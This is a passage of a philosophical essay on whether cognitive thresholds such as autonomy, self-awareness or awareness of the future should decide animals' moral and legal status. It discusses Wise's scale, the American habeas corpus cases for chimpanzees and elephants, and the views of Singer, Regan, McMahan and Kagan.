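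The example of the schools supports her argument less than it seems to. People who believed that a child should be educated whatever his abilities had a reason to educate the next child too, but people who free an ape because it reasons and recognises itself have no such reason to free a hen. Whether the first step leads to another depends on the argument that persuaded people to take it, and the Great Ape Project deliberately borrowed its argument from its opponents.

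### Wise's scale of autonomy

Steven Wise, the lawyer who later founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, wanted an argument that a judge could use. In *Legal Rights for Nonhuman Animals*, he distinguished two kinds of argument for a right and illustrated them with women's campaign for the vote. A liberty argument is based only on facts about the claimant, such as that women need the vote to control the direction of their own lives, whoever else has it. An equality argument is based on a comparison with those who already have the right, such as that women share whatever interest justifies giving men the vote. He thought both arguments could support rights to bodily liberty and bodily integrity for chimpanzees and bonobos.

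Wise needed a test for which other animals could do so, and in *An Argument for the Basic Legal Rights of Farmed Animals* he describes one based on practical autonomy. An animal has practical autonomy if she can desire something, can intentionally try to get it, and has enough sense of self to understand, even dimly, that she is the one who wants it and is trying to get it. This standard is much lower than Kant's. Wise thought this was the kind of autonomy most humans have, and that most judges accept it as enough for basic liberties.

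*Drawing the Line* (2002) scores species on a scale that Wise took from Donald Griffin, the zoologist who had revived the study of animal consciousness. According to Famous Trials' *Comparing Species*, a score expresses how certain people can be that a species has autonomy, from 0.0 if it definitely doesn't to 1.0 if it definitely does. Close relatives of humans start with an advantage, because similar behaviour in a similar brain probably has a similar cause. The cut-off for legal personhood was 0.70. Wise gave chimpanzees 0.98, and he thought any species that recognised itself in a mirror should get at least 0.90. Dolphins scored 0.90, Alex the parrot 0.78, African elephants 0.75, dogs 0.68 and honeybees 0.59.

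Alex's score shows how Wise's method worked. Parrots are very distant relatives of humans, so kinship counted for little, and nobody had shown that grey parrots recognise themselves in mirrors. That kept Alex out of the top band. But he knew about a hundred words and seemed to grasp colour and shape as abstract ideas. According to Salon's review, *"Drawing the Line" by Steven M. Wise* (2002), he also wasn't fooled when somebody moved a hidden nut from one container to another. Wise weighed this evidence without a formula and settled on 0.78, which left roughly a one-in-five chance that Alex lacked practical autonomy. To decide how a court should handle that doubt, he borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which regulators act against a serious harm before they are sure of it. Wise considered treating an autonomous being as a thing a very serious harm, so for him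 a one-in-five chance that Alex was not autonomous did not justify treating him that way.

Richard Cupp, an American law professor and the most persistent academic critic of these efforts, thinks the precision of Wise's scores is spurious. In *A Dubious Grail*, Cupp (2007) points out that Wise rests practical autonomy on consciousness while admitting that scientists and philosophers can't agree on what consciousness is. He also says that courts don't reason by precaution, but put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change and usually require at least that a claim be more likely true than not. If Wise's scores are the probabilities they are supposed to be, however, that standard would admit more animals than Wise does. A honeybee, at 0.59, is more likely than not to have practical autonomy, yet Wise's stricter cut-off excludes both bees and dogs. Cupp expects judges to demand far more than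 the ordinary civil standard before they agree to anything so disruptive.

An animal can fail the test because the evidence points the other way or because nobody has collected any. Salon reports that dogs, at 0.68, fell just short partly because formal studies of their intelligence were rare. Wise himself says that pigs, cows and chickens may have all of a chimpanzee's mental abilities, or some, or none, and that those who make billions from these animals have never bothered to find out. This lack of research doesn't raise the threshold, but it does explain why chickens seldom appear in arguments about clever animals, which Francione also noticed.

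Wise used autonomy as his criterion without claiming it was the best one. "If I were Chief Justice of the Universe", he wrote, the capacity to suffer might be enough. He didn't expect real judges to accept that, because the consequences for farming and research would overwhelm them. He believed that people's deepest assumptions change "funeral by funeral", as each generation finds a new idea a little less strange than its parents did. So he would start with a few animals whose freedom would place little burden on society. For animals that fell short, he suggested partial rights, on the model of a severely impaired person who may not go out alone but may move freely at home.

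This candid account of setting a threshold confirms part of what Francione suspects, since the choice of autonomy over suffering reflected what people would accept as well as what animals are like. But Wise chose autonomy to get legal protection for animals. His tactic also carries a risk. In *Think or Be Damned*, Rogers and Kaplan (2006), two scientists who study animal minds, support better protection for clever species but warn that the barrier between protected and unprotected animals can be harder to remove than to put up. Researchers have tested only a small fraction of vertebrate species for these abilities, so a law that followed the research would leave most animals unprotected, and perhaps worse off than before.

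### Chimpanzees leave the laboratory

When Francione wrote in 2006 that people knew how similar apes are and went on exploiting them in laboratories, several governments had already restricted or ended experiments on great apes. In 1997 the British Home Secretary announced that the government would stop licensing them. Cavalieri quotes the reason given, that the apes' cognitive and behavioural characteristics "mean it is unethical to treat them as expendable for research". New Zealand restricted such experiments by law in 1999 and Sweden in 2003. Knight adds in *The beginning of the end for chimpanzee experiments?* that the Netherlands, the last European country to do invasive research on chimpanzees, outlawed it from 2004, and that Austria's 2006 ban also covered gibbons. Japan stopped in the same year. A nearly complete ban across the European Union took effect in 2013.

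The British statement is a very direct counterexample to Francione's claim that animals can never meet the threshold. The government accepted certain facts about the minds of apes, said that those facts made one use of them wrong, and ended that use without first requiring apes to show better syntax.

Francione's best reply is that the bans were easy to adopt because they stopped little research. British laboratories hadn't experimented on great apes for years when the ban came, and Knight counts only about half a dozen countries besides the United States that were still using chimpanzees in the early 1990s. The United States is a better test, because it had more than a thousand chimpanzees in laboratories and scientists who wanted to keep them there.

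The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, began breeding chimpanzees in 1986 to study AIDS, but they turned out to be poor models of the human disease. The agency suspended breeding in 1995, and in 2007 one of its centres made the suspension permanent. Cost was a major reason. A laboratory chimpanzee lives for decades, and Knight puts the cost of keeping one for life at $300,000 to $500,000. He also took a random sample of 95 chimpanzee studies and found that about half had no citations from later papers in the databases he searched.

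In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee advising the NIH concluded that most current research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed allowing an experiment only if no other method would work and the experiment could not ethically be performed on people. Two years later the NIH decided to retire all but fifty of its chimpanzees. Researchers submitted a single application to use the remaining fifty, then withdrew it. In November 2015 the NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that the agency would retire those chimpanzees too.

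So the Americans stopped experimenting on chimpanzees when the animals had become expensive and not very useful. That explains the timing and supports Francione's view that people act on similarity only when it suits them, but it doesn't explain what happened to the chimpanzees afterwards. Laboratories kill rats they no longer need. Congress had decided in 2000 that surplus research chimpanzees must go to sanctuaries, and the government accepted the cost of feeding them for life, although killing them would have been far cheaper. Only some regard for chimpanzees in particular explains that decision, and the obvious source of that regard is their likeness to people.

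Francione was therefore wrong that animals' known similarity to humans changed nothing, though he was largely right about its limits. Knight put the number of primates in American laboratories at about 58,000 a year, nearly all of them monkeys. In 2007, 433 members of the European Parliament signed a declaration calling for a timetable to end all experiments on primates, but the European law that followed still allows experiments on monkeys under certain conditions. Cavalieri's second step has been slow. The retired chimpanzees gained protection from one harmful use, but they did not gain the right not to be property, and somebody still legally owns them.

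### Tommy and the capacity for duties

Courts could have given apes that right. Wise's organisation sought it through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge orders a jailer to justify holding somebody. Austrian campaigners had already asked courts to appoint a legal guardian for Matthew, a chimpanzee taken from West Africa in 1982 for research. They pointed out that he recognised himself in a mirror and used tools, but the courts refused.

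In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project asked a New York court to free Tommy, a chimpanzee living alone in a cage in a shed. Its papers included statements by primatologists about chimpanzees' memory, planning and self-awareness. The trial judge refused, but hoped that the effort would continue. A year later, five judges of the state's Appellate Division unanimously refused as well. They didn't dispute the primatologists' evidence, and they allowed that the lack of any precedent for treating an animal as a person did not settle the matter. They rejected the claim because of an argument about duties:

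1. Legal rights belong to a social compact, in which people accept responsibilities in return for the rights they receive.
2. Only a being that can bear legal duties can take part in such a compact.
3. A chimpanzee can't bear legal duties, and nobody can hold it legally accountable for what it does.
4. So a chimpanzee can't have a legal right to liberty.

The judges drew on articles by Cupp, who had opposed personhood for animals on this ground for years. In *A Dubious Grail* he warns that granting it would damage moral responsibility and the "societal compact". He also answers the objection that babies have rights but no duties, replying that a baby may grow up to become the next Einstein. A person in a permanent vegetative state won't recover, but Cupp says that other people's emotions and values tie them to her, and that most people feel a "bond of sameness" with her that they don't feel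 with even the most intelligent animal. He similarly argues that corporations and ships, which the law treats as persons for some purposes, stand in for the people who own or run them. He would rather have the law strengthen human responsibility for treating animals well than make animals persons.

The judges responded to the point about babies in a footnote, writing that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but that humans collectively have that ability. This resembles the philosopher Carl Cohen's view that rights belong to kinds of being rather than to individuals.

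Cavalieri had answered a version of this argument from De Waal, who wrote that rights make no sense without responsibilities. She relies on a distinction made by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. If A has a right against B, then B certainly has a duty to A. It doesn't follow that A has a duty to B, and anyone who thinks it does must argue for it. For example, a baby's right to food gives her parents a duty without giving her one. Cavalieri also finds it strange that the ability to recognise other beings' interests should entitle humans to override those interests.

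In his 1993 chapter, Francione had accepted the third premise, that apes lack duties. He wrote that apes can't commit crimes and that the law should treat them like children, with guardians to act for them. He therefore needs only to deny the second premise, that rights depend on duties. That premise is the weak one, because the law already doesn't make children's rights depend on duties. Cupp can repair it by saying that rights depend on belonging to a community whose normal members have duties. But then the individual chimpanzee's abilities make no difference, and Cupp has to defend the importance of the community.

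To try to meet the new requirement, the Nonhuman Rights Project went back to court for Tommy and a second chimpanzee, Kiko, with statements from Jane Goodall and others that chimpanzees have duties and responsibilities to each other and to people. In 2017 another panel of the Appellate Division ruled that these abilities didn't amount to a capacity to bear legal duties. When the Project brought up infants and people in comas, the judges answered that such people are still human beings and members of the human community.

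The judges' requirements seemed to shift very much as Francione describes, but the requirement to be human was there from the start. Campaigners first argued that chimpanzees are autonomous, and the judges responded that rights also require the capacity to bear duties. When campaigners submitted evidence of that capacity, the judges said that chimpanzees still weren't human. The 2014 footnote, written before anyone submitted that evidence, had already based the rights of impaired people on what humans can do collectively. The discussion of duties made it look as if something other than being human was deciding the case.

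In 2018, New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal seeking habeas corpus for chimpanzees. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with the decision on procedural grounds, but wrote separately to reject the argument that chimpanzees cannot have rights because they cannot bear duties. Infants cannot bear duties either, he noted, yet nobody would refuse habeas corpus to a parent acting for an infant. He wrote that a chimpanzee might arguably not be a person but was undoubtedly more than a thing.

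### Happy and the elephants after her

The Project had meanwhile taken up the case of Happy, the Asian elephant who had passed the mirror test and whom the Bronx Zoo kept apart from other elephants. Bryant calls her enclosure "grossly insufficient". In 2020 a trial judge, Alison Tuitt, described Happy as an intelligent, autonomous being who was more than a legal thing and might be entitled to liberty. Tuitt accepted the evidence but dismissed the petition because the decisions about Tommy and Kiko bound her.

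In June 2022 New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that nobody disputed that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care and compassion. But she said that a species' autonomy, intelligence and emotions do not decide who can use the writ of habeas corpus, because they are not what qualifies a human prisoner to use it either. The writ protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans". The majority also worried that if Happy had a right to liberty, people would have to ask the same question about farm animals, laboratory animals, pets and guide dogs, and it thought the legislature should decide on such a change. New York judges had also objected that the Project wasn't really asking for freedom, since it wanted to move the animals from one kind of confinement to another.

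The two dissenting judges gave weight to the cognitive evidence. Rowan Wilson traced the history of the writ and showed that judges had used it for enslaved people, wives and children when the law denied them most other rights. He thought the court had to decide whether holding this elephant in this place was unjust, and that the evidence about what elephants are like bore directly on that. Jenny Rivera wrote that if humans without full rights and duties can challenge their captivity, so can "any other autonomous being, regardless of species", and by that standard Happy already qualified.

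Advocates of legal personhood for animals often cite the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man whom an English court freed in 1772 on a writ of habeas corpus. Cupp points out that the precedent is awkward for them because Somerset's lawyer relied on the difference between a man and a dog. When he asked on what principle a man could "become a dog for another man", he took it for granted that anyone may own a dog.

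After the New York cases, judges in other states spent less time on philosophy. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6-0 against Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the decision depended on whether an elephant is a "person" under the state's habeas corpus statute, not on the court's regard for these majestic animals. The court held that an elephant is not. Later that year a panel of the Michigan Court of Appeals refused a petition for seven chimpanzees at a zoo in the state's Upper Peninsula, reasoning that the common law treats animals as property, not persons.

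The Michigan Supreme Court left that ruling in place in July 2026 (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). But Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard the case in light of scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn", according to Coleman (2026) in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*.

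A Pennsylvania appeal court was blunter in October 2026, in a case about five more elephants, which belong to the Pittsburgh zoo. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, calls them chattels, an old legal word for movable property, and rejects the appeal in one sentence: "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." The judge then adopts the reasoning of the trial judge, Mary McGinley, who had called elephants "extraordinary nonhumans" before consulting the statute and two dictionaries. Pennsylvania's definition of a person includes corporations, partnerships, trusts and "natural persons", and McGinley took the last phrase to mean human beings. Her ruling doesn't discuss what elephants can do, because their abilities were irrelevant on her reading.

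In June, McKay (2026) reported in *Hawaii’s Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants’ Bid for Freedom* that the court had agreed to hear a petition for Mari and Vaigai, two wild-born elephants who have spent decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. In November, Angarone (2026) reported in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* that the court was still considering it.

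### Whether the judges raised the threshold

Most of the American refusals aren't evidence of a raised threshold. The Colorado and Pennsylvania judges never set a cognitive requirement, and the New York majority of 2022 considered one and rejected it for both humans and elephants. Wise had supposed that most judges treat practical autonomy as enough for basic liberties, but he seems to have misread them. They had protected people who had autonomy, but not because of it, so even an elephant with a perfect score on his scale would have lost.

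In these courts, Francione's conclusion holds up better than his explanation. No cognitive feat by Happy would have won a vote from the majority, but nobody pretended that one could. The criterion was membership of the human species, as it is for Epstein, and the judges didn't answer the charge of speciesism that this criterion invites.

Judges may not think it is their job to decide the moral status of animals. A judge who interprets the word "person" in a statute is asking what legislators meant by it, and may believe that elephants ought to be free but that the legislators plainly weren't thinking of elephants. A court's refusal to recognize an elephant as a person is therefore weaker evidence of what people in general think of animals than Francione might like.

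DiFiore's worry about farms and laboratories gives Francione stronger support, because the court listed the uses of animals that a ruling for Happy would threaten. Judges do often consider how far a new rule would reach, and they may do so without any personal interest in eating animals. But inconvenience to farmers is a poor moral argument against freeing an elephant. Cupp himself observes that fear of economic upheaval was the strongest reason slavery lasted as long as it did in the United States.

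The Pennsylvania ruling also shows how property status can perpetuate itself. The elephants can't ask a court to end their owner's control because they are property, and they remain property because no court will hear them. Francione's theory predicts this circularity. Better evidence about elephant minds can't end it because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of those minds.

None of this suggests that arguing from sentience would have worked better in court. Wise gave up on that argument because judges seemed to find the capacity to suffer irrelevant, and a judge who rejects an autonomous elephant's case because she isn't human would reject a hen's for the same reason. Francione says that people waste their time proving how clever apes are. That may be sound legal advice, but his own criterion, sentience, faces the same obstacle, and it was the evidence of cleverness that persuaded Rivera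 and Welch.

At least one court case has succeeded. In November 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, María Alejandra Mauricio, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, which took place the following April. Mauricio declared Cecilia a nonhuman legal person. She said she was not giving chimpanzees the rights of humans, but recognising that they are sentient and have a right to live in conditions proper to their species. This is close to Francione's criterion, but Mauricio also dwelt on chimpanzees' reasoning, self-awareness and use of tools, so it is unclear whether she would have ruled the same way for a hen.

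## Awareness of the future and the harm of death

Some of the cognitive thresholds Francione attacks come from philosophers who defend animals. Peter Singer and Tom Regan both thought that a being's awareness of its own future affects how bad its death is. Francione thinks they brought Bentham's mistake into the animal movement.

### Singer on replacing animals

Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by their consequences for everyone they affect and rejects moral rights for both humans and animals. He gives equal weight to equal interests, so a pig's pain counts as much as the same pain in a person. But he thinks a person usually has a greater interest than a pig in staying alive. Francione and the philosopher Gary Steiner collect his statements on the subject in *Challenging Peter Singer's Paternity Claim*, a 2016 post on The Abolitionist Approach. Singer told The New York Times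 in 2015 that a being that can think of itself as existing over time, and so plan its life, "has a greater interest in continuing to live" than one that can't. In 2009 he told an Indianapolis newspaper that he couldn't see the killing of millions of chickens as a tragedy on the scale of millions of human deaths.

Singer's most disputed claim grew out of an old defence of eating meat. In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) quotes the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Without that demand there would be hardly any pigs. Suppose a farmer gives a pig a pleasant life, kills it painlessly, and uses the money to raise another pig that has an equally pleasant life and would not otherwise have existed. The world then contains as much happiness as if the first pig had lived on. If total happiness is what matters, including that of beings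 who exist only because of our choices, it is hard to say what the farmer did wrong. Singer thought this reasoning might be sound for animals with no sense of themselves over time, which he called replaceable. The argument doesn't excuse factory farms, where the animals' lives are not pleasant.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to people. If only satisfied preferences count, a new person's satisfied preferences should make up for those cut short by someone's death. Singer answered by comparing a preference to a debt. Satisfying the preference clears the debt but leaves no profit. If someone dies before finishing a book she badly wanted to write, her debt stays unpaid, and a new person only brings debts of his own. Singer repeated this point on the website of the National Humanities Center (2011), where he wrote that a new being doesn't balance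 the thwarted preferences of the old one.

The debt comparison has the awkward consequence that every birth leaves the world slightly worse off, however happy the life, because everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled. Jeff McMahan, who invented the Superchimp example, rejects the comparison in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), but argues on other grounds that some animals, and some human beings, are replaceable while persons are not. Francione might find it telling that McMahan keeps the special protection for persons while rejecting Singer's argument for it. But philosophers sometimes find better reasons for a conclusion that was already right, and McMahan had been working on his own reasons for more than twenty years.

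Singer later changed his mind about the basis of ethics, and in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek he defended hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. For a hedonist, self-awareness matters only if it changes how much a being can enjoy or suffer. Hedonism therefore removes the self-awareness threshold, but hardly in the way Francione wants, because it makes people replaceable in principle too. Only side effects such as grief and fear would count against replacing them.

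Francione and Steiner also quote a sentence from *Practical Ethics* in which Singer seems to raise the threshold. He writes that even if some animals are self-aware, they are "not self-aware to anything like the extent that humans normally are". An animal found to be self-aware would then seem not to be self-aware enough. In Singer's defence, he had said that self-awareness makes the interest in living greater, which already allows for degrees. And when he became convinced that great apes met his standard, he campaigned for their right to life.

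### Regan's lifeboat

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan argued that every "subject-of-a-life" has inherent value, meaning value that doesn't depend on its usefulness to anyone, and that all subjects-of-a-life have it equally. He rejected the idea that individuals are containers for happiness, so that one individual's happiness may be destroyed as long as it is replaced in another. As Steiner explains in *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005), a subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, perception, memory, emotions, and a sense of the future, including its own. It can act to get what it wants, it remains the same individual over time, and its life goes well or badly for it regardless of how others use it. Regan was confident that this describes mentally normal mammals aged one year or more.

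Being a subject-of-a-life is a more demanding test than sentience. Dorf (2016), in *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience*, points out that an animal could feel pain and still not be a subject-of-a-life. Regan distinguished pain from suffering, which he thought had to extend over time. He said that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for inherent value but might not be necessary, so an animal that falls short may still have inherent value, though his argument doesn't establish that it does.

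Regan then imagined a lifeboat carrying four normal adult humans and a dog, with room for only four. He thought the dog should go overboard, because the harm of death depends on the opportunities for satisfaction it takes away, and a human would lose more of these than a dog. He added that the number of dogs makes no difference: "A million dogs ought to be cast overboard" if necessary to save the four humans. He compared losses one individual at a time, and he thought no single dog would lose as much as any one of the humans, however many dogs there were.

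The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom Steiner quotes, soon objected that inherent value was supposed to belong to the container and not its contents, yet Regan looks at the contents in the lifeboat case. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, agrees that Regan abandons his principles there, but thinks he was right to because the principle of equal worth was mistaken. Francione devoted a 1995 article, *Comparable Harm and Equal Inherent Value*, to the dog. He and Steiner later objected that Regan had argued for equal value on the grounds that nobody could find a non-arbitrary way to separate normal adult humans from animals. If death is a far greater harm to humans, that difference is a non-arbitrary way to separate them.

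But Regan's lifeboat case doesn't undermine the right not to be property, because one being can have more to lose than another without any difference in how others may use them. A doctor with one ventilator may give it to a patient of twenty instead of one of ninety because the younger patient has more life ahead. That doesn't imply that the hospital may experiment on the older patient. Regan could say the same about the dog, and he opposed all harmful animal experiments, including those that might save human lives.

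Regan's claim about the million dogs is harder to defend. If one of the humans had only a few years left and each dog had ten, it isn't obvious that every dog would lose less by dying. Regan explained the difference partly by saying that rational beings can take satisfaction in thinking impartially about moral choices, which a dog can't do. Francione's charge seems fair here, because Regan chose a pleasure that only humans have and treated it as the highest kind.

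Sherry Colb, a law professor at Cornell who died in 2022, made a similar criticism in a 2019 lecture in Regan's memory. According to the Culture & Animals Foundation, which co-sponsored the lecture, she doubted that humans have more opportunities for satisfaction than animals, and mentioned her own dog's passion for table scraps. A dog may well enjoy its supper more than its owner enjoys anything that day. But this doesn't show which of them would lose more by dying, because the owner may have another forty years of only slightly weaker pleasures.

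In the abstract of the published lecture, Colb argues that Singer and Regan, despite their differences, agree that humans are entitled to much more than animals are. She asks why people who write in defence of animals so often feel the need to say so, and thinks that saying it does damage even in an unrealistic hypothetical case. She would replace both men's criteria with sentience. Three years before the lecture, in *Sentience and Honorary Membership in the Club of the Morally Entitled*, Colb (2016) wrote that she and Michael Dorf were regularly challenged to require something beyond sentience while promoting their book on abortion and animal rights. Francione asks what justifies ranking humans above animals, and Colb also asks what people gain by repeating that ranking.

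### Wanting to live, and losing a life

Besides his argument from evolution, Francione gives another argument that every sentient being has an interest in continuing to live. He and Steiner grant that humans may be the only animals with an autobiographical sense of self, and they assume for the sake of argument that most animals live in an eternal present. They then describe a person with total amnesia, who remembers nothing of the past and can't form new memories. This person also lives in the present, but she is aware of herself in each moment and wants to get to the next one. They think it would be absurd to say that she has no interest in staying alive, and they think an animal is in the same position.

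The comparison between animals and people with amnesia shows that a life story isn't necessary for wanting something. It is less clear that the amnesiac, or a cow dozing in a field, wants the next moment itself. The cow may want shade, or to be near her calf, without wanting to continue existing. People with amnesia also usually keep their earlier character and tastes, so they aren't as cut off from their past as the comparison requires.

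Francione doesn't need to prove that a cow wants to go on living to argue that death harms her. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan distinguishes what is in someone's interests from what they are interested in. A vaccination is in a toddler's interests even though she would rather avoid it. Similarly, next summer's grass can be in a cow's interests even if she has no idea that there will be a next summer. On the most widely accepted explanation, death is bad because it deprives the one who dies of further good life, and a cow can lose that just as a human can.

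Dorf uses this explanation to argue against the idea that killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's plans. Someone killed suddenly and painlessly never feels her plans fail. She is worse off because she loses the rest of her life, and an animal without plans loses that too. Many people would reply that a plan can fail without anyone noticing, and that a novelist who dies halfway through a book has lost something extra. They may be right, but plans are then only one of the things lost in death, and animals without them still have much to lose. Lamey (2019), in *A View to a Kill*, argues that killing can harm even animals that have no desires about the future and no conception of themselves through time, so whoever kills them owes a justification.

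Singer doesn't quite deny that an animal loses something by dying. In the passage from *Animal Liberation* that Francione and Steiner quote against him, he discusses whether a new animal makes good "the loss to the animal killed", so he assumes there was a loss. They read him as saying that the animal loses nothing, but his view is that the world may lose nothing when somebody replaces the animal. That view is strange for other reasons, since the replacement does nothing for the animal that died.

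### Years lost and the discount for connection

Once everyone agrees that sentient animals lose something by dying, a defender of capacity-based criteria can give up the threshold and make the more modest claim that mental abilities affect how much a being has to lose, and therefore how strong its interest in living is, but not whether it has that interest. McMahan gives the most detailed version of this reply.

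He thinks the strength of an interest in some future good depends on how big the good will be and how closely the being is connected now to itself at that later time. The connections are psychological and come in degrees. They include remembering an earlier experience, getting something one wanted earlier, and keeping the same beliefs or character. To find out how bad a death is, we add up the future goods it prevented, giving less weight to each one the weaker the connection is.

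A calculation can illustrate this. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, gives natural lifespans of about thirty to thirty-five years for cattle, fifteen for pigs and eight for chickens, and the ages at which farmers usually kill them. He also says that pigs are more connected to their futures than cows, and cows more than chickens. He gives no numbers for connection, so the ones below are made up, with 1 as perfect connection. The calculation assumes that a year of life is equally good for everyone and that the harm of death equals the years lost multiplied by connection.

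| | Age at death | Years lost | Average connection | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 years | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Cow | 3 years | 27 | 0.15 | about 4 |
| Pig | 6 months | 14.5 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Chicken | under 1 year | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Counting years alone, killing two of these cows destroys more good life than killing the person. After the discount, it takes ten cows. McMahan also believes that an animal's years are usually less good than a person's, which would raise the number further.

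McMahan's discount can be justified by thinking only about humans, and he did not devise it to rank animals lower. If only lost years counted, the worst possible death would come immediately after conception, when the most life lies ahead. Hardly anyone believes that this is worse than the death of a twenty-year-old. McMahan's explanation is that the twenty-year-old has memories, hopes and attachments that reach into the lost future, while an embryo has none. The discount also answers Francione's complaint that nobody can say whether an animal must be connected to its future for seconds, hours or days, because McMahan's account requires no particular span.

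McMahan also considers a case close to the amnesia example, in which a process will erase his memories, beliefs and desires while he stays conscious, and somebody will then torture him. He thinks it would be rational to be afraid. Continuity of consciousness alone therefore gives a being some stake in what is about to happen to it, though McMahan thinks it gives a much smaller stake, if any, in distant pleasures. This supports Francione's claim about the next moment better than his claim about the rest of the animal's life.

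The discount produces some odd results. Suppose a vet can save a dying animal, which will then have a few happy days, five years of feeling nothing much either way, and finally weeks of intense suffering. The happy days are close and count almost fully, while the suffering is far off and shrinks. The account therefore seems to recommend saving the animal for a future that contains more misery than happiness. McMahan admits this and adds a second principle, which many people accept about having children. The prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a happy life is not a reason to create anyone. He applies it to animals in three steps:

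1. If an animal has no psychological connection to itself beyond the immediate future, its living on is like a new animal's coming into existence.
2. There is a reason to prevent a bad life from starting, but no reason to start a good one.
3. So there is a reason to let such an animal die if its future would be bad, but no reason, for its own sake, to keep it alive if its future would be good.

On McMahan's view, painlessly killing an animal wholly unconnected to its future would be like preventing its birth. This is close to Singer's account of the replaceable pig, but McMahan doubts that pigs are so unconnected and suspects that only much simpler animals are.

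McMahan's conclusions about farming are also less favorable to meat-eating than the table might suggest. An animal's connection to its future self is strongest over the near future, so next month's pleasures are discounted only slightly. He thinks it possible that the satisfaction an animal would get just from eating over the next month outweighs the extra pleasure people get from choosing meat over a vegetarian meal, even if the animal's interest is small.

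The size of interests doesn't explain everything McMahan believes about killing. He considers a person who has one day left to live and will spend it lying in bed. Killing this person takes away very little, yet it seems seriously wrong. McMahan's explanation is that the killer fails to respect an autonomous person, whose nature and capacities give him rights. Unlike the scale for the harm of death, this further protection depends on being a person, so a being must again meet a threshold to receive it. Francione cares most about this kind of protection because it doesn't vary with how much a being would lose.

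### Kagan's hierarchy

The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan goes further in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, which summarises the book, he calls the view that equal interests count equally "unitarianism" and his own view "hierarchy". He starts from the idea that the features that make a being matter, such as agency and the capacity for well-being, come in degrees. Unless something prevents it, he says, we should expect a being with more of those features to count for more.

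Kagan's claim differs from the claim that a person has more to lose. Suppose a person and a dog have equally bad headaches. Singer would say the headaches matter equally. Kagan would multiply each by the sufferer's moral status, so if a dog's status were half a person's, its headache would matter half as much. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan considers the related question of whether most animals have an intermediate status that makes their suffering matter less than a person's.

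Kagan's main argument is about fairness. Many people think that we should help the worst off first. A mouse's life contains far less well-being than almost any human life, so if mice have full status, they seem to have a stronger claim to help than poor people do. Kagan finds this incredible and concludes that mice have a weaker claim because their status is lower. DeGrazia (1991), in *Response*, had also thought it staggering to deny differences in status, since we would then have no more reason to save a person than a trout. But the trout is a poor example, because anyone who thinks that the person has much more to lose already has a reason to save the person, even without giving the trout's loss less weight.

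Kagan calls the way people now treat animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he worries that readers will mistake his book for a defence of it.

### Whether a scale can be rigged

Francione's charge doesn't apply to a pure scale, on which moral weight rises smoothly with ability, because there is no threshold to raise. An animal that learns something new counts for a little more. But Kagan doesn't keep his scale pure, because a smooth scale would also rank ordinary people, counting the quicker ones slightly more than the rest. To avoid this, he proposes that moral rules should suit the limited abilities of the people who have to follow them. People can't reliably apply dozens of levels of status, so he expects about six at most.

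He offers an illustrative ranking but doesn't insist on the details. Persons are at the top, followed by great apes, dolphins, whales and squid. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits, cows and squirrels, then other birds, fish and reptiles, and finally insects and spiders. All normal adult humans share one level. If a hen proved cleverer than anyone thought, her status would rise only if she were clever enough to reach the next level, so there are again thresholds that could be raised.

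Kagan does leave the top level open. He would give a golden retriever the same status as a human if a vitamin enabled it to write poetry and discuss its summer plans. His reason for having levels is also respectable, since it is about human memory and judgement. His view that the rules must also allow for what people can bring themselves to do is more worrying. He thinks this may raise the status of severely impaired humans, but it isn't clear why the same allowance couldn't lower the status of pigs if people find it too hard to stop eating them.

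Researchers must also decide what a scale measures. Figdor's *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism* discusses memory for particular events, which the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished from memory for facts in 1972. People often describe it as remembering what happened, where and when. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported that scrub-jays, which hide food, remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, and stopped looking for worms that would have rotted. By 2005 Tulving also required an awareness of mentally revisiting the past, which he thought only humans had. He had already linked this kind of memory to such awareness in 1985, long before anyone tested the jays, so the 2005 requirement may not be the raised threshold it appears to be.

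The psychologist David Premack then questioned whether a jay remembers anything except hiding food. Figdor supposes, for the sake of argument, that he is right and that we rank species by how many areas of life their memory covers, with humans first. This might be a good scale for psychologists, but she asks why it should be a moral one. A person who picks the feature after seeing the results can always find one on which humans come out ahead, and Figdor writes that "Only honesty stops the humanist from engaging in goalpost-shifting." She also claims that no evolved ability can make one kind of life worth more than another. This may conflict with Francione's own view, since sentience presumably evolved too and he thinks it gives a hen a moral status that a cabbage lacks.

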